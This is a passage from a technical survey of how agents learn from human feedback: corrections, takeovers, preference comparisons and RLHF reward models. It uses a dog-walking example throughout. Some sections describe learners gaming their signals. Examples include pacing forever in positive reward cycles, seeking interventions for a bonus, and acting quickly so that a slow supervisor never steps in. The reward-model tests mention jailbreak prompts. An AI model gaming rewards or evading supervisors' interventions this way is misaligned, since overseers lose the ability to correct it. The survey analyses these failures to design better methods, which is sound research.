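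If some praise is only encouragement, praise is weaker evidence than scolding. Suppose the owner praises every right move and, to encourage the dog, 40% of wrong ones. Praise is then only 2.5 times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one, while a scolding always means the move was wrong. Advise gives praise and scolding equal weight, so it would overestimate how strongly praise indicates a right move.

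Sophie's teachers also gave more feedback as training went on, at least over the first three quarters, whereas other studies found a decline. Some participants said they became more willing to give feedback once they realised it was working. Many stopped clicking on objects when they saw that it made no difference. People may therefore stop using a kind of signal if the robot ignores it.

### Four meanings of a tug on the lead

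Suppose the dog turns right at P2, towards the garden, and the owner tugs the lead upwards. The tug could mean at least four things, which require different changes to the dog's policy.

| Meaning of the tug | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| Going right was wrong | Right becomes less likely at P2, but up and down both remain possible |
| Going up is right | The dog chooses up at P2 |
| Go somewhat further upwards | The dog's direction at P2 shifts upwards by an unknown amount |
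| Take a different course from here | The moves at P2, P3 and P4 may all change |

The third meaning needs a dog that can walk at any angle, as a real one can.

Confusing these meanings can teach the learner the wrong behavior. If the owner pulls the dog back to P1 just to save a flower, the owner means only that going right was wrong. A dog that takes the pull as a demonstration learns to turn back at P2. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid getting into that situation, not simply copy the braking.

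The meanings also differ in how much information they carry. Praise for one move carries at most one bit. If the three moves at P2 are equally likely to be right, ruling one out provides 0.58 bits and naming the right one provides $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Leading the dog all the way from P2 to the house settles the moves at P2, P3 and P4. These have $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$ possible combinations, so this provides up to 4.2 bits.

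### How well and how long people advise

More informative feedback helps only if people can give it accurately and are willing to keep giving it. In the Mountain Car study, people who suggested the car's next action were almost twice as accurate as those who judged its last action.

The people making suggestions also kept going for longer, giving advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). The share of steps they responded to was almost twice as large, but with only ten people per group this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Most people in both groups were content with how much time they had spent.

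The advisers who made suggestions also felt that the car followed their advice better. Bignold and colleagues count this difference as statistically significant, but they set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly this result's p-value, rather than the usual 0.05. The experiment's design may also explain the feeling, since the car always carried out a suggestion at once, whereas a judgement only changed its reward by one point and the car learned slowly.

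The accuracy result is much stronger, but it may not apply to harder tasks. Participants knew what to suggest because the researchers had already explained the best way to drive. Someone watching a robot tie a knot may recognise a bad movement without knowing how each joint should have moved.

### Corrections that give only a direction

A teacher who can't name the right action may still know which way to change the agent's action. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) compares such a teacher to a tennis coach who asks for a slight change in the angle or force of a stroke. *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) adds that the teacher must understand how changing the action affects the result.

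Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar built a method around such signals and called it COACH, for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. It has no connection with MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, which learns from praise and punishment. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) sets out the rule. For each dimension of the action, the teacher sends $h = +1$ for more, $h = -1$ for less, or nothing. The designer chooses a step size, $e$. The learner also predicts the teacher's corrections and uses the size of its prediction, $H$, to decide how far to move:

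$$H \leftarrow H + \beta\,(h - H) \qquad\qquad \text{change in action} = |H|\,h\,e$$

Suppose the dog heads right from P2, at an angle of 0 degrees, and the owner wants it to go straight up, at 90. Let $\beta = 0.5$ and $e = 40$ degrees. Three upward tugs raise $H$ to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the dog turns by 20, 30 and then 35 degrees, reaching 85. A tug the other way then lowers $H$ to about −0.06 and turns the dog back by only 2.5 degrees. Repeated corrections in one direction therefore produce large changes, while a reversal produces a small one, which suits a teacher making fine adjustments near the target.

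Each signal has three possible values per dimension, counting silence, so it carries at most 1.58 bits per dimension. A robot arm with a seven-dimensional action could in principle receive about 11 bits at once, though few people could correct all seven dimensions together. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to camera images and let designers link dimensions that usually change together.

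*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises COACH-type methods for treating each corrected action as the best one. The first tug turned the dog to a heading of 20 degrees, which was an improvement but still led into the garden. If the dog stored 20 degrees as the right answer and practised it later, it would undo the next two tugs. The alternative is to remember only what the teacher conveyed, which is that the dog should head further up than it did. That is still true once the dog has reached 85 degrees, so the old correction stays useful.

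### Corrected trajectories

Some teachers can steer a robot through the difficult part of a task. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, combined such corrections with a simple judgement of good or bad in a method called CEILing. The robot starts with ten full demonstrations and then practises while the teacher holds a gamepad. Every step receives a weight, $q$:

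- A step has $q = 1$ if the teacher does nothing.
- A step the teacher corrects has $q = \alpha$, the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps so far. If the teacher has corrected 15% of steps, each of these counts about 5.7 times as much as an ordinary one.
- A step has $q = 0$ if the teacher has pressed a button to mark the behaviour as bad. This continues until the teacher presses it again.

The robot learns to imitate the stored actions in proportion to their weights by reducing the loss $-q\log\pi(a \mid s)$. It ignores steps marked bad rather than learning to avoid them.

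Twelve people took part in tests on four simulated tasks, such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger. Five people trained the robot on each task, using each interactive method for 100 attempts. The table shows the average success rates across the four tasks.

| Method | What the robot learns from | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | Demonstrations only | 38% |
| Good-or-bad judgements | Its own actions, except those marked bad | 49% |
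| HG-DAgger | Corrected actions | 73% |
| 100 demonstrations | Demonstrations only | 75% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Corrected and uncorrected actions | 85% |
| CEILing | The same, except actions marked bad | 92% |

The interactive methods also used the ten initial demonstrations. Teachers using CEILing corrected 14% to 21% of steps and marked 1% to 7% as bad, and training took about 20 minutes. Corrections helped far more than judgements alone. However, the judgement-only method did not use criticism to make an action less likely, so the result doesn't show how well TAMER or Advise would have performed.

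The advantage of discarding bad steps is less certain. CEILing scored 2 to 11 points higher than Intervention Weighted Regression on each task, but results varied between users by similar amounts. Participants said they marked behaviour as bad when they couldn't correct it, for example after the gripper twisted into an awkward position. Less skilled teachers benefited most. On a physical robot, CEILing succeeded in 78% to 98% of attempts across four other tasks, after at most 41 minutes of training. It tied with Intervention Weighted Regression on one of these tasks and beat it by 2 to 12 points on the others.

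### Pushes as evidence about the goal

CEILing copies the corrected movement, but a robot can instead try to infer why someone pushed it. *From Action Labels to Sets* describes how Bajcsy and colleagues (2017), among others, turn a correction into a comparison between two trajectories. The robot assumes that the person prefers the corrected trajectory to the one it had planned, and looks for an objective that would explain this preference.

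Suppose the dog at P2 plans to go right, up and right, through G1. The owner pushes it onto the route up, right and right. The dog describes each route by its features $\phi$, here the number of garden tiles and the number of steps, and gives each feature a weight. A simple update raises the weight of whatever the corrected route has more of:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\phi(\text{corrected}) - \phi(\text{planned})]$$

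Both routes take three steps, but the planned route includes one garden tile and the corrected route includes none. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight of a garden tile falls by 0.5 and the weight of a step stays the same. Of the grid's 24 moves, 12 enter the garden, and the dog now has a reason to avoid all of them, even though the owner pushed it only once.

This generalisation is also the main risk. The corrected route includes one more tile in the left column than the planned one. If the dog counted those tiles as a feature too, the same push would teach it equally strongly to keep to the left. A later push at P4 could show which feature the owner cares about. If the dog plans to go down through G1 and G2 and the owner pushes it straight into the house, the two routes differ in garden tiles but not in left-column tiles. If the dog has no feature that distinguishes path from garden, it can't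 learn what the owner cares about from any number of pushes.

### Takeovers as a negative signal

RLIF uses less of the teacher's input than CEILing. The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method maximises the total. The agent also stores the person's actions in its memory as experience, without assuming they are good. It can therefore outperform its teacher, provided the teacher can tell when something is going wrong.

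Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with experts of varying ability. The experts usually took over when their own action was clearly better than the agent's, according to a reference estimate of action values. The table shows results with the weakest experts, scaled so that a strong reference policy scores 100.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
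|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The first two tasks show how much the timing of interventions matters. The simulated experts judged well even though they acted badly, because the reference estimate could be much better than their own policy. RLIF's results got worse with less accurate estimates. In tests with a human operator, a robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and then succeeded in every attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

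RLIF treats takeovers as punishments to minimise. As with the reward interpretation, the agent may never finish the task. RLIF creates no positive reward cycles, because no step earns more than 0, but it may give the agent no reason to finish. For example, if the owner takes hold of the lead only when the dog enters the garden, pacing between P1 and P2 forever earns 0, the same as going home.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses this problem by comparing policies that keep takeovers to a minimum. The less the true reward can differ between two such policies, the more informative the takeovers are. If the owner stops every wrong move, only the target policy keeps takeovers to a minimum. If the owner guards only the flowers, so do both walking home, with a return of 0.729, and pacing endlessly, with a return of 0. In the paper's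 simulation of a landing craft, the supervisor took over when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

Their remedy, RIFT, also makes the agent stay close to its earlier policy, $\pi_0$. If $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big],$$

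where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones and $\omega$ sets how much that matters. Suppose the dog used to go up from P2 45% of the time, right 45% and down 10%. If takeovers rule out going right, then, ignoring later moves, it will go up 82% of the time and down 18%. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective causes no more takeovers than the earlier one. With it, the craft landed. But the earlier policy has to contain some useful knowledge of the task. If the dog was already pacing, it will carry on.

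### When people actually take over

RLIF's simulations rely on an assumption about when people intervene. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* by having eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control, and trained strong reference policies to estimate the value of each state and action.

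People tended to take over after the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or begun to fall, but the robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. This is a problem for a learner that attributes a takeover only to the last action. People's corrections were also worse than both the reference policy and their own full demonstrations. Some corrections followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

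Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated teacher that is more likely to step in when the value has risen by less than a set amount over the last $k$ steps. Tests with this teacher ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with people, one of 720 possible orders. Simulated teachers that reacted to single actions or at random matched the human tests less well.

The learning method Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions worth exploring. The robot receives the task's reward for success, plus a bonus, $b$, for each step under human control. It also weakly imitates the person's actions.

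A bonus for being corrected could easily backfire. Suppose the house gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner leads the dog from G1 up to P4 whenever it enters the garden. With $b = 0.5$, an ordinary learner would value going right from P2 at

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 1 = 1.26,$$

while going up is worth only 0.81. The dog would walk into the garden in order to be rescued.

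Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. One counts only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for later steps. Going up from G1 is then worth $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$, so if the dog is in the garden, it has a strong reason to repeat the owner's correction. But going right from P2 is worth 0.81, the same as going up, so the dog has no reason to go into the garden. When the researchers used a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

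Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF failed to learn within the available time. On a physical arm, with one person intervening, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than other methods' across three tasks, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also improved robots that started from a large pretrained model. These robots fitted a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best alternative, and poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70%, compared with 30%. Each pouring figure comes from only ten attempts.

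These results weaken the case for relying on takeovers alone, especially when a task reward is available. They don't contradict RLIF's success at inserting pegs, because the tasks, operators and training times differed.

### When nobody steps in

A supervisor not stepping in is also a signal, and it is as ambiguous as silence after an action. CEILing treats it as approval and stores the robot's action as an example to imitate. RLIF gives it a reward of 0. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık model how people decide when to intervene, which lets the robot also learn from steps without an intervention. They report that a handful of interventions can be enough to learn a policy.

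The findings on progress suggest that a learner can't safely assume people approved of the steps just before a takeover. If people wait until a robot has stalled, they have already watched several unhelpful actions without reacting. If the dog cuts across G1 and is back on the path at P4 before a slow owner can pull the lead, it never experiences a takeover and may learn to cross the flowers quickly. A learner can reduce this problem by waiting before it counts an action as approved, and by withdrawing approval from recent steps when a takeover follows.

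The absence of a takeover is also weaker evidence of approval when the owner may not be watching. Suppose a move has a 60% chance of being right, and an attentive owner stops 80% of wrong moves and no right ones. If the owner watches half the time, the absence of a takeover raises the chance that the move was right to 71%. If the dog barks first and the owner then watches 95% of the time, it raises the chance to 86%.

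To warn its teacher at useful moments, an agent needs to detect two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing experience, as when the dog enters G4 for the first time. An agent can detect it by training several copies of the policy and checking whether they disagree. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or conflict in the signals, as when the owner has sometimes led the dog up from G1 and sometimes left. An agent can look for it by checking where its policy keeps failing to match the stored feedback.

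An agent that checks only for missing experience would stop asking about G1 after a few visits, even though the owner's answers still conflict. Asking again can help if the conflict came from random slips, because correct answers should gradually outnumber wrong ones. If the owner likes both directions equally, more answers won't reveal a preference, and the dog may as well choose either.

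## What a choice between two behaviours means

People can often say which of two behaviours is better even when they can't say how good either one is. Many systems therefore show people two clips of an agent's behaviour, or two answers from a chatbot, and ask which they prefer. A learning algorithm then fits a reward model to the choices.

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with scores. In the button-pressing study by Yu and colleagues, people used the scale differently from one another and changed their standards between viewings. Someone comparing two clips judges both at the same moment, so a generous mood doesn't favour either clip. Choosing between whole clips also takes less work than commenting on every step. According to Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, comparisons are also popular because researchers assume people find them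 easier than scores.

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, and any difference between the clips could be the reason for it. A dog owner who prefers one walk to another might like it because the route was cleaner, because it was faster or because it ended nearer the house. The owner might also be judging what happened to the dog or how sensibly the dog acted.

### From scores to probabilities

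Most of these systems use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, $u$, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)/T}}{e^{u(a)/T} + e^{u(b)/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[u(a)-u(b)]/T}}$$

The *temperature*, $T$, sets how often people choose the option with the lower score.

| Difference in score | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
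|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |

The model assumes that people often pick the worse option when the two are close in quality, and almost never when they are far apart. Someone who presses the wrong button one time in ten, whether the question is easy or hard, doesn't fit this assumption.

The algorithm learns the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If people choose one clip over another 73 times out of 100, the best estimate of the difference between the clips' scores is about 1 at a temperature of 1. A difference of 2 at a temperature of 2 fits the same record equally well, so the choices alone aren't enough to tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one. Designers usually fix the temperature at 1, so the learned scores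 reflect both how strong the preference is and how carefully the person chose.

### The sum of rewards and the regret

The formula leaves open what the score measures. The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to *regret*, which is how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

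$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the state and action values under the best policy. Each term is an advantage with its sign reversed, but the comparison is with the best policy, not with the dog's present habits as in COACH. A clip's regret therefore stays the same as the dog improves. When every move has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel:

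$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the walk ends at the house, and the owner doesn't mind the garden. In one clip the dog walks three steps towards the house, from P1 to P4 along the path. In the other it walks the same three steps backwards, from P4 to P1.

| | Towards the house | Away from the house |
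|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the first tile | −4 | −1 |
| Value of the last tile | −1 | −4 |
| Regret | −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0 | −1 − (−3 − 4) = 6 |
| Chance of being chosen, by sum of rewards | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret ($T = 1$) | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Few owners would find these clips equally good. The sums are equal because they leave out where each clip starts and ends. If both clips started on the same tile and ended at the house, the two accounts would give the same prediction, so they differ mainly on excerpts.

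Choices based on sums can also leave the goal undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect choices between clips of equal length. If each step earned 1 instead of costing 1, the best policy would be never to go home, yet any two three-step clips that stopped short of the house would still tie. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while choices based on sums may not.

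The accounts also differ in how luck affects a choice. Suppose the dog can make a safe move worth 0 or a risky one that gains 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who chose by sums and never made a mistake would rank the lucky gamble first, the safe move second and the unlucky gamble last. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then lose on average. Mistakes would help to tell the two prizes apart, because their frequency shows how large the differences in sums are. Someone who chose by regret would prefer the gamble with the prize of 11 to the safe move even in a clip where the gamble failed, because it gains on average.

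The main weakness of the regret account is that it requires people to recognise good behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to do this in tasks they don't know well.

### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues compared the two accounts using a game in which a van drives on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. People on Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

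The researchers used *cross-entropy loss* to measure how well each account predicted these choices. The loss is lower when an account assigns higher probabilities to the answers people gave. Random guessing had a loss of 0.69, the sum of rewards 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to assigning a typical answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the choices better than the sum of rewards, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because people could answer "same" and no model can do better than a random guess on a tie.

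More direct evidence comes from pairs of clips whose total rewards differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more (p < 0.0001), which total reward cannot explain.

Regret, the better account of the choices, also made learning more feedback-efficient. With training sets of about 18 to 91 choices, the regret-based learner found near-optimal behaviour more often than the sum-of-rewards learner. With about 180 or more, both always found it. The data favoured the sum-of-rewards learner, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices specifically to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than a van that moved at random. All the human choices came from one task whose rules the researchers had taught, so the size of the benefit in other tasks is uncertain.

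### An advantage mistaken for a reward

A learner that assumes the wrong account can still succeed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by sums of rewards. The learner fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the choices. These numbers are advantages, which in the example are 0 for a step towards the house and −2 for a step away. The learner then maximises them as if they were rewards.

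If the numbers are exact, this mistake is harmless. The best step from every tile scores 0, so no plan can total more than 0, and the dog gets that total by going home. The dog also learns faster with these numbers because it can tell immediately whether each step was right. The potential formula described earlier would produce the same numbers if each tile's potential were its best possible return.

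The danger is that the learned rewards might be too high or too low by the same amount at every step. Choices between clips of equal length reveal only differences in total reward, so they can't expose this error.

| Amount added to each step | Step towards the house | Step away | One step each way | Dog that maximises the sum | Dog that takes the best-scoring step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes home | Goes home |
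| 1.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Paces forever | Goes home |

Adding 1.5 turns pacing into a positive reward cycle, even though the owner never praised a step and made no mistakes. Subtracting a constant instead makes every loop lose points, so an agent that should patrol forever may look for a way to end its task.

The two ways of using the numbers led to different performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which way would do better. Knox and colleagues recommend that the clips include time after the task ends, with the reward for that time fixed at 0, to give the learner a reference point. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not fully remove the error.

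Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem because it usually treats each answer as a complete task. The chatbot learns to give the highest-scoring answer without counting the scores of later answers. This is the correct way to use an advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that this may explain why the method works despite its doubtful assumption about human choices. The problem could return if a chatbot used the same reward model to plan a whole conversation.

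### Changing how people choose

A designer can also try to make people choose as the learner expects. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

In the first experiment, people saw either the sum of rewards or the regret next to each clip, but were not told to use it. Their choices shifted significantly towards whichever measure they saw. This is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

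Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. But a learner that used choices from the people taught to use sums still behaved comparatively poorly, so it was not enough for people's choices to match the learner's assumption. When people trained on the delivery game judged clips from a different game, those taught to use sums kept doing so, while those taught to use regret did not. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired from learning about regret and then a new game. Simply rewording the question had a significant effect only for some accounts in some settings.

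In these experiments, people who had learned the same rules and rewards made different choices depending on what the researchers showed, taught or asked them. A choice therefore reflects how the designer asked for it as well as what the person wants.

### Raters with different aims

The choices discussed so far came from people with the same goal. Reward models for chatbots usually combine choices from many people, whose goals may differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or even the day of the week.

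One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Should it mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students? Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and always prefer the answer without the grant, while the other 20% always prefer the answer with it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the choices gives the answer without the grant a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39.$$

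A lead of 1.39 corresponds to a person who prefers to leave the grant out but picks the other answer one time in five. None of the students behaves this way, because they form two groups that disagree with each other but each choose consistently. The model represents that disagreement as carelessness within a single group.

The reward model also doesn't reflect how much each group cares. Suppose hearing about the grant is worth 10 points to a low-income student and $-1$ point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Mentioning it is then worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points to the average user, but the reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out.

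Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the pooled model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. Borda count is a voting rule that gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone. More raters would not solve the grant problem, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. Pooling is safer when differences between raters affect all options in the same random way, because the combined ranking then usually matches the ranking by average value.

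Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of scores. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide range indicates that something missing from the input affects how people judge the option.

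Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful chatbot answer and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction each rater had followed. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully.

| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
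|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The single-score model trained on both kinds of choice scored harmful answers higher far more often than the harmlessness model did, and it was less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness model.

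The distributional models detected the conflict. In the normal version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the data was mixed. Estimating a range made the models safer only when each answer was judged by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. These figures are for reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot.

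### One formula for every signal

A comparison is an explicit choice between two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that praise, corrections and even switching a robot off are choices too, but from options that nobody lists. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, the probability that a person chooses $c$ is

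$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two clips, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The signals differ in which options the person chooses from and in what those options stand for.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
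|---|---|---|
| Comparing two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Leading the dog home | Every route the owner could have taken | That route |
| Tugging the lead | Every tug the owner could have given | The dog's planned route, bent by the tug |
| Stopping the dog | Stop it or do nothing | Standing still, or the dog's planned route |
| Praising or scolding | Praise or scold | What the dog did, or what the owner expected |

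The last row makes praise a comparison with expected behaviour, which is close to the advantage interpretation.

With a shared formula, a learner can combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities and work out which kind to request next. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern for teachers who make no mistakes. Demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions when there were only five signals, because each one beats many alternative routes, but comparisons ruled out the most when signals were unlimited. The paper also shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible.

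The formula misleads a learner that has the wrong set of options. Suppose a wheelbarrow blocks P3, and the owner leads the dog from P2 to the house through G1 and P4. The only other three-step route crosses two garden tiles, so the owner has chosen the route with fewer. The dog starts out thinking a garden tile is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 to the owner. If it knows the options and assumes $\beta = 1$, it becomes 73% sure that the owner dislikes walking on the garden. If it hasn't noticed the wheelbarrow and thinks the alternative was the path, it becomes 73% sure that the owner likes walking on the garden.

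Assuming the wrong error rate causes a different problem. Suppose the path is clear, but the owner absent-mindedly takes the route through G1. A dog that assumes $\beta = 1$ becomes 73% sure that the owner likes walking on the garden, while one that assumes $\beta = 5$ becomes 99.3% sure. Setting $\beta$ too low is safer, but the dog then learns less from good signals. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge both risks and warn that a robot with a wrong model of its user could learn a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

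### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, most of which involved walking robots or driving. The kinds were scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description assigned a value to a group of similar situations and actions. For example, an owner might say that stepping onto any garden tile is bad.

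In each task, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, and the two kinds based on descriptions generally produced the best agents. Scores and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions as noise increased, but moderate noise sometimes improved the resulting agents, especially with corrections.

A reward model's accuracy also poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from it. Demonstrations produced reward models that matched the true reward poorly, but an agent trained on one of them walked almost as well as an expert. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback for one simulated robot but did no better than the average kind for another.

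A program with access to the true reward generated all the feedback, usually 10,000 examples of each kind, so these results show what each kind of feedback can contain rather than what people would provide. The program created the descriptions by grouping similar situations and averaging their true rewards, which would be much harder for a person. It also based its comparisons on sums of rewards, so the main results don't show how learners would perform with people who choose by regret.

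### What raters of language models mean

When people compare two chatbot answers, the question of sums or regret matters less, because each answer is usually treated as a single action. It is still unclear why the rater preferred one answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of such choices with raters' written explanations, reports that 49.4% of the explanations contained words related to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to length. The keyword search missed other wordings, so these shares are probably too low. A reward model that receives only the choice has no way to identify which of these qualities decided it.

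Raters may not read everything they compare. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read before choosing and found that they tended to skip the later parts of answers, especially of answers they rejected. A rejection may therefore be weak evidence of how good the end of an answer was. Raters reread some of the text in 54% of trials, and those who reread were more likely to agree with one another.

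Many choices also change when people see the same question again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If their preferences were fixed and their mistakes independent, each choice would have been right about 80% of the time. The researchers left choices marked as slight preferences out of their later tests because they were so inconsistent. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry assumption that people make more errors when two options are close.

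Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether every answer reflects a fixed preference. Survey researchers have long known that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and others form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues expect both to be common when raters judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support, and less common when one answer is clearly better. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors should mostly cancel out, so a shift this large suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction. Some of them may also have held different views, and removing these raters would have discarded those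 views along with the errors.

Raters may also choose the response they think a system should learn to give, which is not necessarily the one they would rather receive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

Repeating a question can show that a rater has no settled view, but it can't show that raters interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question in such cases. If raters understand the question the same way and still disagree, a single score will misrepresent some of them, however carefully they answer.

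## Ways to learn from fewer human judgements

Even a learner that interprets people's choices correctly may need more of them than one person will make. Some methods need fewer human signals, others need fewer steps in the environment, and a few reduce one by using more of the other.

### A reward model that fills in between questions

Deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can comment on all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let a reward model grade the agent in the person's place. Three processes run side by side:

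1. The agent acts and learns, using the model's predictions as its rewards.
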